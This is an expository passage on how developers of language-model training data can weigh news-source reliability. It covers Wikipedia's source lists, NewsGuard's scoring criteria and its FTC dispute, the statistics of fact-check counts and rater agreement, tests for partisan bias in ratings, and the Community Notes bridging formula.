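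Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, gives some idea of what happens without such a list. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis compared the two in *What did Elon change?* (2025) and found that much of Grokipedia closely followed Wikipedia's text, but its citations differed greatly. Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable or have blacklisted. It had dozens of citations to sites such as Infowars, which publishes conspiracy theories, and the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

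Using Wikipedia's list to judge a rival that rejects Wikipedia's standards is a little circular. But Triedman and Mantzarlis also used quality ratings from outside researchers, and these supported the same conclusion. Stormfront would be a worrying reference even without either list. An article may cite the forum to document what its members believe, however, so a citation count overstates the problem somewhat.

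Wikipedia's editors deprecated Grokipedia in early 2026. Its articles that derive from Wikipedia are copies, so even when they are accurate, they add no evidence for an editor or a language model that has already read the original.

In February 2026 editors also blacklisted archive.today, which stores copies of web pages, and began removing about 695,000 links to it. Jon Brodkin reported in Ars Technica that the site had carried out a denial-of-service attack, which floods another website with traffic, and had altered some of its stored pages. The attack alone would justify blocking links to protect readers, but the alterations also destroy the site's value as evidence, because people use an archive to prove what a page used to say. Someone who wants to know how the CDC's vaccine page changed, for example, needs unaltered copies.

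### Verdicts in other languages

All of this describes English Wikipedia. D'Ignazi and colleagues report that 12 other languages have their own lists, but the English one is by far the most extensive, and most of the more than 300 language editions have none. Editors of Persian Wikipedia rely heavily on Iranian state media, several of which English editors have deprecated. In 2022 the East StratCom Task Force, a European Union team that tracks Russian disinformation, found that the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions cited pro-Russian sites that English Wikipedia had blacklisted.

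Some of these differences are real disagreements, and others arise because a small edition has too few volunteers to argue about every source. Applying the English verdicts in every language is probably right for a network of fake news sites, since a fabricated story is false in any language, but it is riskier for ordinary newspapers. English-speaking editors know much less about a Vietnamese daily than about the Daily Mail, and they may have discussed only its English edition. An outlet's reliability can differ between languages. These editors trust Al Jazeera's English service, for example, more than its Arabic one.

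Wikipedia's editors have no recorded opinion on most of the world's news outlets, in English or other languages. Several organisations employ people to rate outlets systematically, including thousands that Wikipedia's editors have never debated.

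## Using outlet ratings from professional raters

Professional raters assess outlets one at a time against a fixed checklist, whether or not anyone has complained about them. They give each publisher or web domain as a whole a score or grade, called an outlet rating. Developers can buy thousands of these ratings in machine-readable form, but most checklist items concern how an outlet behaves, and only some concern whether its claims are true.

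### How NewsGuard scores a website

The journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded NewsGuard in 2018. By February 2026 the company had rated 38,742 news sources, 12,765 of them websites, according to its federal court filing, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). NewsGuard sells the ratings to advertisers and individual readers, and its *News Reliability Ratings* also lists AI providers among the users.

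An analyst trained in journalism judges each website against nine criteria. A site gets all the points for a criterion or none. The weights below come from NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last revised in April 2026.

| Criterion | Points | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| No significant level of false content | 22 | Stating as fact what abundant scientific evidence contradicts |
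| Responsible reporting | 18 | Taking quotes out of context |
| Corrections | 12.5 | Deleting errors without telling readers |
| News and opinion kept apart | 12.5 | Pushing a viewpoint through story selection without disclosing it |
| Honest headlines | 10 | Headlines that often misrepresent the article |
| Ownership disclosed | 7.5 | Hiding the parent company |
| Advertising labelled | 7.5 | Vague labels such as "From Our Partners" |
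| Editors named | 5 | No way to contact anyone in charge |
| Authors named | 5 | Bylines with only a first name or pseudonym |

If the analyst thinks a site may fail any criterion, NewsGuard asks the publisher for comment. It includes any reply in the site's "Nutrition Label", a written report that explains the score with examples. At least one senior editor and both chief executives review every label before publication. NewsGuard calls sites that score below 60 unreliable and gives its strongest warning to those below 40. It used to show readers only a green or red mark, with the split at 60, but NewsGuard's *Note to Users* announced that they would see the exact score instead.

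NewsGuard's total score is a poor measure of how often an outlet's claims are true. A site that passes only the criteria for false content and responsible reporting gets 40 points, which is unreliable on NewsGuard's scale. If it then discloses its owner, labels its advertising and names its editors and authors, it gets 65 and passes without changing its reporting. A site that fails on false content and responsible reporting but meets every other criterion gets 60, which is also a pass. Real sites seldom look like either. A publisher that prints serious falsehoods usually fails to correct them too, which would lower the second site's score to 47.5. But both results are possible, and an unreliable publisher can easily gain up to 25 points through these disclosures alone. NewsGuard reports that more than 2,000 websites have improved their transparency or credibility practices after dealing with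 its analysts. That's good for readers, but a developer would need to know how many of those sites became more accurate.

The rule on corrections makes less sense outside newspapers. To pass, a site that has existed for at least a year must publish at least one correction a year. Every daily paper makes errors, so a paper that publishes no corrections is hiding its errors. But a specialist who publishes twenty careful articles a year might have nothing to correct, and would lose 12.5 points for it. NewsGuard admits that its rule on authors has a similar weakness, since an excellent outlet that would endanger its reporters by naming them can score at most 95.

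An outlet's political lean affects its score only indirectly, through the rule on news and opinion. A magazine that investigates one party's officials can pass if it tells readers about its perspective. Factual statements in opinion pieces count towards the score, but opinions don't. This is close to the distinction between reliability and lean that a developer needs. But an analyst still has to decide whether an outlet's choice of stories is "clearly one-sided", and could notice one-sidedness more readily in outlets whose politics differ from their own.

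The rule on false content also depends on judgement, because NewsGuard doesn't set an error rate that counts as significant. *NewsGuard and Uncle Sam*, from the conservative Capital Research Center, criticises an older version of the rule, which asked whether a site "repeatedly" published such content and didn't set a number either. Critics quoted by the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, call the criteria subjective. They're right, but NewsGuard publishes its reasons, its examples and the names of the people who wrote and edited each label, so an outsider can dispute a particular decision.

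### What a score of 20 can mean

A total also hides which criteria a site failed. Crovitz (2024), in *NewsGuard Statement*, gave the score of Newsmax, a conservative cable network and website, as 20 out of 100. That put it in the bottom 15% of more than 10,000 websites. If the weights were the same then as they are now, Newsmax can have reached 20 in seven ways:

| Criteria passed | Sum | Number of ways |
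|---|---|---|
| Corrections or news and opinion, plus ownership or advertising | 12.5 + 7.5 | 4 |
| Ownership and advertising, plus editors or authors | 7.5 + 7.5 + 5 | 2 |
| Headlines, editors and authors | 10 + 5 + 5 | 1 |

Newsmax can't have passed the criterion on false content, which alone is worth 22 points. It can't have passed the one on responsible reporting either, because that would leave 2 points to account for and no criterion is worth 2. It must therefore have failed at least six of the nine criteria, including these two, which bear most directly on accuracy. Matt Skibinski of NewsGuard told the Washington Free Beacon that Newsmax had so much false or misleading content that it scored below a Chinese state media outlet.

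The other seven criteria remain uncertain. Newsmax passes on corrections in two of the seven combinations and fails in five. A developer would want to know which is true, because if an outlet retracts its falsehoods, a program could match the corrections to the articles. So it's worth buying the nine separate results instead of the total. The developer can then ignore the labelling of advertisements and give more weight to false content.

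### Raters with other methods

Media Bias Fact Check, a website run by Dave Van Zandt, grades factual reporting and political lean separately. Its *Newsmax* entry, updated on 21 October 2026, rates the network's bias at 7.4 (Right) and its factual reporting at 5.2 (Mixed). Developers want separate grades, but here the two overlap. Van Zandt's reasons for the Mixed grade include "strongly one-sided political coverage" as well as repeated failures to verify claims. One-sided coverage is a form of political lean, so if it also lowers the factual grade, the outlet is penalized twice for the same thing, and a model that learned from the factual grades would learn to distrust partisanship.

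The rating also changed a lot in a short time. In August 2025 Media Bias Fact Check still rated Newsmax Questionable, citing conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and numerous failed fact checks. The network's reporting may have improved since then, but Van Zandt's rules also contributed to the change. Media Bias Fact Check considers only the last five years and ignores errors that an outlet has corrected, so some of Newsmax's unsupported claims about the 2020 election, vaccines and climate change no longer count. Newsmax settled the lawsuits over its election coverage, including one with Dominion Voting Systems, a maker of voting machines, for $67 million in 2025.

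A five-year window makes sense for someone deciding whether to believe tonight's broadcast, but much less for pretraining, because the corpus may still contain articles from 2020 and their false claims are still false. A developer who applied ratings downloaded in November 2026 to old text would give those articles better ratings than one who used ratings downloaded in August 2025. Developers can avoid this by keeping dated copies of the ratings and matching each article to a rating from its own period.

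Ad Fontes Media, another American rating company, uses different scales again. Its *Newsmax Website Bias and Reliability* gives the website 28.34 for reliability, on a scale from 0 to 64, and 13.38 for bias, on a scale from −42 on the left to +42 on the right. The reliability score is 44% of the maximum, against 20% from NewsGuard. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because each company decided where to put the middle of its scale and neither number is a percentage of true claims. A developer can compare the companies better by ranking the outlets both have rated, once by each company's scores, and checking whether Newsmax comes in roughly the same place.

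The Journalism Trust Initiative, started by the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders, certifies an outlet's procedures rather than its content. An outside auditor checks that the outlet has rules on matters such as ownership, editorial independence and corrections. Nobody has to decide whether a disputed story was true, which leaves less room for political judgement. But an outlet can follow every procedure and still be wrong, and a careful newsletter with one author may never apply. A certificate is therefore weak evidence in an outlet's favour, and the lack of one is almost no evidence about its accuracy.

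### Why fact checks don't add up to a score

Fact-checkers judge single claims. For example, one of the failed checks that counted against Newsmax concerned a post falsely saying that Pope Benedict XVI and the Vatican had asked President Biden not to attend Benedict's funeral. Such a verdict can be excellent evidence about the claim, but a count of an outlet's failed checks is a poor rating of the outlet. Fact-checkers sensibly look for claims that seem doubtful and are spreading, so the claims they check are far from a representative sample of what the outlet publishes.

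Suppose a share q of an outlet's claims is false, and fact-checkers examine each false claim with probability f and each true one with probability t. If they always reach the correct verdict, the share of checked claims that fail is

qf / [qf + (1 − q)t]

If 2% of an outlet's claims are false, and 10% of its false claims (f) and 0.1% of its true claims (t) are checked, the share of checks it fails is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.00098), or 67%. For an outlet with twice as many false claims, the share is only 81%. The failure rate therefore greatly exaggerates how often both outlets are wrong and understates the relative difference between them.

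Counting failed checks instead of calculating their share doesn't help. Suppose a national outlet and a local one each publish 10,000 claims, including 200 false ones. If checkers examine 10% of the national outlet's falsehoods and 1% of the local outlet's, the national outlet will have 20 failed checks and the local one 2, although they're equally accurate. Similarly, if checkers examined a larger share of one political side's falsehoods, the ratings would have a partisan bias even if every verdict were correct.

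A developer could in principle correct for this by dividing each count by the chance that a checker examined the claim, but nobody knows those chances. A random sample of claims avoids the problem, but it costs more because most of the claims in it will be true and uninteresting.

### How far raters agree, and why it isn't proof

Raters use different methods but mostly agree about which outlets are better than others. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023), Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings and found generally high correlations between them. In a press release from the Complexity Science Hub, an Austrian research institute, University of Graz professor Jana Lasser cited this result as showing that NewsGuard's ratings are in line with those of other raters.

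By contrast, D'Ignazi and colleagues found that an index built on Media Bias Fact Check's grades corresponded only loosely with Wikipedia's perennial sources list. This may be partly because Wikipedia's verdicts are about something different, whether editors should cite a source in an encyclopedia. It may also be because the list contains sources that people argue about.

A simple model shows how much the correlation between two raters depends on which outlets are included. Suppose each rating is the outlet's true quality plus the rater's own independent error. If quality has a variance of 400 across all outlets and each rater's error has a variance of 100, the correlation is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. If only middling outlets are included and their quality has a variance of 25, the correlation falls to 25 / (25 + 100), or 0.2, although the raters' errors are no larger. Agreement that a news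 agency is better than a hoax site contributes a lot to a high correlation, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to do with the outlets in between, which are the ones that most need a rating.

High agreement can also come from a shared mistake. If quality instead has a variance of 300 and both raters also make the same error, with a variance of 100, the correlation is (300 + 100) / (300 + 100 + 100), which is 0.8 again. Comparing the ratings can't distinguish the two cases. If most raters had the same politics, or had all read the same mistaken fact check, they could agree closely and still be wrong.

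Raters share material. Media Bias Fact Check takes its failed fact checks from organisations such as Science Feedback, and at least one Wikipedia editor relied on NewsGuard when arguing about Fox News. Agreement between raters is therefore good evidence that they aren't scoring outlets at random, but only moderate evidence that the scores track accuracy. Testing whether they do requires checking the outlets' claims. A balanced panel can help with mistakes that come from the raters' politics.

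### Outlets that nobody has rated

Raters begin with the outlets that many people read. NewsGuard says its ratings cover publishers that account for more than 95% of online engagement with news. Microsoft, which built NewsGuard's ratings into a search tool for students, gave roughly the same percentage for the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy in an older help page. It warned that an unrated site isn't necessarily bad, and that most unrated sites just have smaller audiences.

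This coverage is less useful for a language model, because an article with ten readers can take up as much of a pretraining corpus as one with ten million. NewsGuard had rated 12,765 websites by February 2026. Even if all of them were among the domains that D'Ignazi and colleagues found in Wikipedia articles, they would make up only 3.4% of those domains. Many of the remaining domains aren't news sites, but a developer still has to decide how far to trust them. Small local papers and outlets outside the best-covered countries are likely to be missing too. NewsGuard also doesn't score platforms such as sites where anyone can publish, although these hold a great deal of text.

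Existing ratings go out of date. NewsGuard updates its scores "periodically" but doesn't commit to a date. A newspaper could change owners and dismiss its fact-checkers while its old score remains in use, much as CNET's reputation lasted for a while after its sale.

Lin and colleagues filled gaps in the ratings by estimating each missing rating from those that other companies had given the same domain, which produced combined scores for 11,520 domains. Their method works only for domains that somebody has already rated. The model of D'Ignazi and colleagues can also score unrated domains because it uses editors' behaviour on Wikipedia.

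On climate articles, 83% of that model's warnings were correct, but the share could be much lower where unreliable sites are rarer, even if the model works just as well. Suppose it catches 83% of unreliable sites and wrongly flags 17% of reliable ones. In a collection that is half unreliable, 83% of its warnings will be correct. If only a tenth of the sites are unreliable, it will correctly flag 8.3% of the collection and wrongly flag 15.3%, so only 35% of its warnings will be correct. A developer who deleted every flagged site would then mostly delete reliable ones, many of them small or local. It would be better to use such a prediction to slightly adjust an unknown site's estimated reliability, and to have people review the sites that contribute the most text. Asking a chatbot for ratings takes less work than either, but its answers may reproduce its existing source preferences.

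### The dispute with the Federal Trade Commission

Both liberals and conservatives have complained about NewsGuard. Consortium News, a left-leaning website with a low score, sued it in 2023, and a federal judge dismissed the case in March 2025, holding that the ratings were protected opinion. The conservative complaints have had more effect because some people who agreed with them went on to run government agencies.

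In November 2024 Brendan Carr, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Apple and accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". That month Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, claimed that NewsGuard had led advertising boycotts against conservative and independent media. In January 2025 President Trump named Carr and Ferguson chairmen of their agencies.

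On 20 May 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records. NewsGuard says the order covered practically everything it had produced since 2018, including reporters' notes and its customers' identities. A month later the FTC proposed conditions for a merger between two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic. The draft conditions would have stopped the merged company from directing advertisers' money according to publishers' "political or ideological viewpoints".

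Newsmax objected that the draft, which concerned political lean, would still let Omnicom use NewsGuard. In the final order of 26 September, the FTC replaced the draft's terms with a restriction on services that judge whether news reports are true or whether outlets follow "journalistic standards or ethics". The restriction would therefore apply even to a rater that scored accuracy perfectly and ignored politics.

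NewsGuard sued on 6 February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for speech the First Amendment protects. It denies any bias against conservatives, pointing out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC and the conservative Daily Caller scores higher than the liberal Daily Kos. It also says it has less than 0.1% of the market for tools that keep advertisements off unsuitable websites, so it could hardly threaten competition. A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called Brill a Democratic activist and donor. Brill replied that his only political work had been for a Republican mayor of New York, when he was a student, and that he hadn't given money to any politician.

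The FTC denied that it was retaliating. It argued that this was an antitrust investigation and that NewsGuard had misrepresented Ferguson's remarks, according to *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026). In March the agency refused to cancel its demand for records. *FTC Won't Quash NewsGuard Subpoena* (Perlman, 2026) described the demand as part of an investigation into an alleged advertising boycott of conservative publishers.

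The FTC's best argument is about collusion, and it doesn't depend on whether NewsGuard's scores are right. A few agencies buy advertising for thousands of companies. If those agencies agree to avoid the same outlets, the outlets can lose much of their income even though few advertisers decided to avoid them. A shared list of ratings could make such an agreement easier to carry out. On 15 April the FTC (2026) and a group of states announced that they had acted to stop "collusion between the nation's largest advertising agencies". But a ban on agreements between agencies would deal with collusion directly. There seems to be less reason to stop one agency from deciding on its own to buy an opinion about accuracy.

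Three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, settled with the FTC that April. They accepted nearly identical restrictions, but with an exception for advertisers who explicitly ask for such a service, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. On 16 April the FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying that the settlement had made them unnecessary. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called this a First Amendment win in a commentary that NewsGuard links on its website. But NewsGuard told the court that the settlement had made things worse by extending the restrictions to more agencies.

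Soon afterwards Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued. According to one of NewsGuard's lawyers, the judge found that the company hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that at a hearing in the autumn, the appeals judges asked the company's lawyer what kind of harm the FTC had caused. They had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

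### Depending on one supplier

None of these orders forbids an AI developer to use NewsGuard. But all four companies that received Carr's letter build large language models, so the pressure extends beyond advertising. NewsGuard says its legal costs approached 30% of what it earns from advertising clients, and that a long-time client decided not to renew its contract after the Omnicom order, citing a need for caution. A developer with a single supplier could lose access to new ratings if the supplier ran out of money or the developer's own lawyers became nervous. A supplier might also soften its scores to avoid trouble. There's no evidence that NewsGuard has done this, but its customers would struggle to detect it from the total scores alone.

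Even without political pressure, the choice of rater can determine whether a filter keeps or removes an outlet. A filter that removed every website scoring below 60 on NewsGuard's scale would have removed Newsmax in 2024, including the Reuters and Associated Press stories it republishes. Newsmax would pass a filter in late 2026 that kept every outlet Media Bias Fact Check rated as having at least medium credibility, and its opinion programmes would be kept too. Before training, a developer can run both filters on the same sample of text and examine by hand the outlets that only one of them removes.

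The developer can reduce the dependence further by saving each supplier's dated results, with permission to keep using them after the contract ends, and by collecting some evidence of its own. It could take random factual claims from outlets in two neighbouring score bands and have people check them without seeing where they came from. If 5% of claims were false in one band and 10% in the other, about 430 claims from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The checking would take a small team a few weeks and would show whether the higher score goes with fewer errors. The developer would also have a measure of accuracy that no supplier can withdraw. To find out whether a rater is stricter with one political side, the team would have to compare the accuracy of left-wing and right-wing outlets with the same score.

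## Checking a set of ratings for partisan bias

Suppose a company rates 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing news outlets, and flags 10 on the left and 30 on the right as unreliable. The company may have applied a stricter standard to the right, the right-wing outlets may be less accurate, or both. The company could even have been lenient with the right, if a fair rater would have flagged 40 of those outlets. We therefore can't tell from the counts alone whether the ratings are biased.

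A developer can test the ratings in three ways: compare outlets of equal reliability, have a politically balanced group judge the same outlets, or check the accuracy of outlets near the cutoff. All three tests require labels showing which outlets lean left or right, and it's best to get these from someone other than the reliability rater. Otherwise a rater who mistakes one-sidedness for inaccuracy will distort both the reliability ratings and the political labels.

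### Controlling for reliability

If the company flags more right-wing outlets only because they are less accurate, it should treat equally accurate outlets alike. Yang and Colavizza (2022), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, applied this logic to nearly 30 million citations in English Wikipedia. They looked up the cited websites in the Media Bias Monitor, which uses the politics of an outlet's Facebook followers to estimate its lean from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). The roughly 4.9 million citations with a score averaged −0.51.

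Perhaps editors were simply choosing reliable outlets, and those happened to have liberal readers. To test this, Yang and Colavizza added factual grades from Media Bias Fact Check, which were available for about 3 million of the citations. They then fitted a regression that predicts lean from the factual grade and the subject of the article. Before small adjustments for subject, it gives these estimates:

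| Factual grade | Estimated lean |
|---|---|
| Very high | −0.40 |
| High | −0.65 |
| Mostly factual | −0.56 |
| Mixed | −0.76 |
| Low | −0.47 |
| Very low | −0.49 |

The lean is liberal at every reliability grade, and it doesn't grow steadily as reliability rises. If the grades are right, a preference for accuracy doesn't explain the lean.

That still doesn't prove editors are biased, because Yang and Colavizza didn't measure what was available to cite. If 80% of the accurate reporting on a subject appeared in outlets with liberal audiences, an editor who picked accurate articles at random would cite those outlets 80% of the time. The Signpost's *Wikipedia's "moderate yet systematic" liberal citation bias* (2023) raises the related problem of choosing a neutral baseline, and one reader commented that most of the English-speaking world is to the left of America.

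A single website can also distort the results. YouTube, for example, has a low factual grade, though it is a platform rather than an outlet with editors. When Yang and Colavizza removed it, the apparent link between low reliability and conservative outlets almost disappeared, and the overall lean became slightly more liberal.

The larger weakness is the control, Media Bias Fact Check. It reviews as few as ten headlines and five stories per outlet, and The Signpost pointed out that Wikipedia's editors considered it generally unreliable. A different control could reverse the result. For example, a list might approve Common Dreams, a progressive news site, and reject Newsmax. On the 0-to-1 scale that Lin and colleagues used to compare raters, Media Bias Fact Check gives Common Dreams 0.75 and Newsmax 0.50, so the list looks reasonable. A group of professional fact-checkers gave them 0.03 and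 0.14, which would make the same list look biased against the right.

Controlling for a second rater's scores can make a rater look biased even when both are fair. Suppose left-wing outlets are 10 points more reliable on average than right-wing ones, and two fair raters score every outlet with independent errors. Within each side, reliability has a variance of 400 and each rater's error has a variance of 100, so a regression of one rater's scores on the other's has a slope of 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. The second rater's scores therefore account for only 0.8 × 10 = 8 points of the gap, and the remaining 2 points look like bias.

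Now suppose the two sides are equally good, but both raters take 10 points off every right-wing outlet. The gap in each rater's scores is again 10 points, and the regression again attributes 8 of them to reliability, with 2 left over. The result is therefore the same as it was with two fair raters. Averaging the scores of more raters wouldn't remove a prejudice they all share, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge about their own combined scores.

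### Asking a balanced panel

A balanced panel gives each political side equal weight, however many people each side has. If Democrats overrate left-wing outlets by as much as Republicans underrate them, the two errors cancel in the average.

For *Fighting misinformation*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked 1,010 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 970 on the survey platform Lucid how much they trusted 60 news sources. These included mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan websites such as Breitbart and Daily Kos, and websites that publish blatantly false stories. MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives the average trust by party in one of the surveys, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column is the mean of the two parties' scores.

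| Type of source | Democrats | Republicans | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Hyperpartisan websites | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news websites | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

With equal weights, all but one of the mainstream sources scored higher than every hyperpartisan or fake one in both surveys. The balanced ratings also correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. This is good evidence that politics alone doesn't explain the fact-checkers' low opinion of the worst websites.

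The panel's ratings were less useful for finer distinctions. The panel trusted hyperpartisan websites no more than fake ones, although a slanted website can publish true stories. It also trusted Fox News slightly more than the average mainstream outlet, whereas Wikipedia's editors rate Fox's political coverage as generally unreliable. The ratings measured trust, and people can distrust an outlet for its lean or trust it out of habit.

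*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a Nature study by Mosleh and four colleagues that used balanced panels to examine a political gap in Twitter suspensions. They sampled 9,000 users who had posted about the 2020 US election, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

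The researchers then measured how often each group had linked to low-quality news before the election. They used 60 news domains, the 20 with the most traffic in each of the mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake categories. Based on ratings from eight professional fact-checkers, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality outlets. The gap was still about fourfold based on ratings from politically balanced groups of laypeople. The team found similar associations in seven other datasets, which covered 2016 to 2023 and 16 countries.

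So the politics of professional fact-checkers can't be the main reason for the gap, and a neutral rule against sharing low-quality news would probably have suspended more Trump supporters. The study doesn't rule out that Twitter was also biased. The users were unusually political, so the ratio shouldn't be applied to conservatives in general.

Lay raters give low scores to outlets they don't know. An excellent local newspaper may therefore score poorly if hardly anyone on the panel has heard of it. Pennycook and Rand found that counting only the ratings of people who know the outlet dramatically reduced the panel's effectiveness, because the people who know a fake news website tend to be the people who like it. They suggest showing raters some of the outlet's content before they rate it. A developer could also hide the outlet's name, so that the panel judges only the articles.

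Giving both parties equal weight doesn't guarantee them equal influence either. *Is trust a zero-sum game?* reports three studies in which both parties trusted a mainstream source more than a source opposed to the mainstream. In the first study, the gap was 1.19 points among Republicans (4.43 against 3.24) and 2.98 among Democrats (5.58 against 2.60). An equally weighted average of the two parties would show a gap of about 2.1 points, with Democrats accounting for 71% of it. Ranking the sources separately within each party before averaging would prevent the side with stronger feelings from dominating.

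A panel balanced between Democrats and Republicans also isn't necessarily neutral about outlets in other countries. Rand told MIT News that the results concern the United States and might not hold in countries with less press freedom. Democrats and Republicans could agree about an Indian newspaper because neither group knows much about Indian politics. For a model used worldwide, each country needs its own panel, and somebody has to decide which of its political divisions to balance, which is much harder in a country with six large parties than in one with two.

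### Comparing accuracy at the cutoff

An outlet that barely fails shows how inaccurate an outlet must be before the company flags it. In the example of the 10 left-wing and 30 right-wing outlets, suppose a research team has people check random factual claims from the flagged outlets just below the cutoff, without seeing the outlets' names. They find that 14% of the claims from the left-wing outlets are false, compared with 8% from the right-wing ones. The company is therefore holding right-wing outlets to a stricter standard, because it flags them for an error rate that it tolerates on the left.

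Bias may explain only part of the gap. Suppose the company in effect flags every left-wing outlet with an error rate above 14%, and 18 of the 100 right-wing outlets also exceed that rate. Under the same standard, the company would have flagged 18 right-wing outlets instead of 30. Of the 20-outlet gap, 12 would then come from the stricter standard for the right and 8 from right-wing outlets' lower accuracy.

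The average error rate of all the flagged outlets can suggest bias in the wrong direction, even though checking them all provides a larger sample of claims. Suppose 20 of the flagged right-wing outlets have an error rate of 9% and the other 10 are hoax sites with a rate of 50%. Their average is about 23%. If the flagged left-wing outlets average 18%, the company appears to be lenient with the right, although it flags right-wing outlets for much lower error rates. Any rater would flag the hoax sites, so including them doesn't help identify the company's threshold for flagging an outlet. Economists who study discrimination in lending and police searches call this the problem of infra-marginality.

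Comparing the two sides takes about 430 claims from each, as many as comparing two score bands. The team needs more if error rates vary between outlets, because claims from the same newsroom aren't independent. There may also be too few outlets near the cutoff. If the company flagged only 10 on the left, perhaps three are close to it, and one careless newsroom could produce the result by itself. The team can include outlets further from the cutoff, but this gradually brings back the problem with averages.

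The checkers can be biased too. Removing an outlet's name doesn't hide the politics of a claim about immigration, so the panel of checkers should be politically balanced. Even professional fact-checkers often disagree. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, they gave the same rating to only about half of 207 articles, though the researchers had chosen material that was more likely than usual to be misleading. The team should expect more agreement on claims it can check against a public record. But if it checks only those, it will miss the vaguer claims on which the two sides' outlets may differ most.

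How to interpret a difference between left-wing and right-wing outlets' ratings depends on what goes into the score. If right-wing outlets lost more points on NewsGuard's disclosure criteria, NewsGuard could flag some accurate outlets without being biased against their politics. A developer could then drop those criteria and repeat the test. Wikipedia's list has no scores, so the developer would have to compare sources on which editors were closely divided.

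If the bias remains, the developer could set a lower cutoff for right-wing outlets. But then an outlet's treatment would depend on its political label, and outlets would have a reason to dispute the label. A better option would be to have people check claims from every outlet near the cutoff and judge those outlets by their measured error rates instead of the company's scores.

### Requiring agreement across sides

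Developers can also require agreement between the sides when they collect ratings. The best-known system of this kind is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a method called bridging.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the original formula, which predicts how user u will rate note n:

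predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The terms are:

- μ is the general tendency of users to rate notes as helpful.
- i(u) is the leniency of this particular user.
- f(u) and f(n) are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.
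- i(n) is how helpful users find the note beyond what the other terms explain. X uses this number to decide whether to display it.

A program estimates all the numbers from the ratings alone, without being given the users' politics. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each i and of μ, but only 0.03 times the square of each f. In the original version, a note counted as helpful if i(n) was at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it was at most −0.08. Notes in between needed more ratings. X has since added other models and filters.

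For a small example, fix μ at 0.4, give no user any leniency, and put every user at either +1 or −1 on the viewpoint scale. Three notes each receive 20 ratings:

| Ratings | Share helpful | i(n) | f(n) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 users at +1, all say helpful | 100% | 0.10 | 0.50 | Needs more ratings |
| 18 users at +1 say helpful, 2 at −1 say not helpful | 90% | 0.10 | 0.50 | Needs more ratings |
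| 10 users from each side, 9 of each say helpful | 90% | 0.50 | 0 | Displayed |

A majority vote would favour the first note, but X would display only the third. The first note's ratings alone don't determine whether it is good or merely popular with one side, because i(n) and f(n) only need to add up to about 0.6. The program penalises a large i(n) five times as heavily as an equally large f(n), so it attributes most of the note's popularity to viewpoint.

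In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw notes that the method had selected were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes that Twitter's earlier voting rule had selected. Republicans in particular found the notes that the new method selected more helpful.

The viewpoint scale also corresponds to partisan divisions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress were on one side of zero, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members were on the other. The position of contributors who cited a news outlet correlated with Ad Fontes Media's bias rating for that outlet (0.744).

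*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (2025) reports that Community Notes marked 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats as misleading, even though contributors with different viewpoints had to agree on each note. The gap is therefore hard to blame on professional fact-checkers. But contributors choose which posts to write about, so a difference in their attention could account for some of it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a smaller gap. Among posts with proposed notes, 12.9% of those by right-leaning Americans and 8.3% of those by left-leaning ones received a note that X displayed. They couldn't count deleted posts, and left-leaning users may delete theirs more often after a correction.

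A developer could apply the formula to outlets by letting n stand for an outlet instead of a note. A better method would be to let n stand for a single article, shown without the outlet's name, and average the results for each outlet, so that brand loyalty matters less. An outlet would then score well only if its articles convinced people on both sides.

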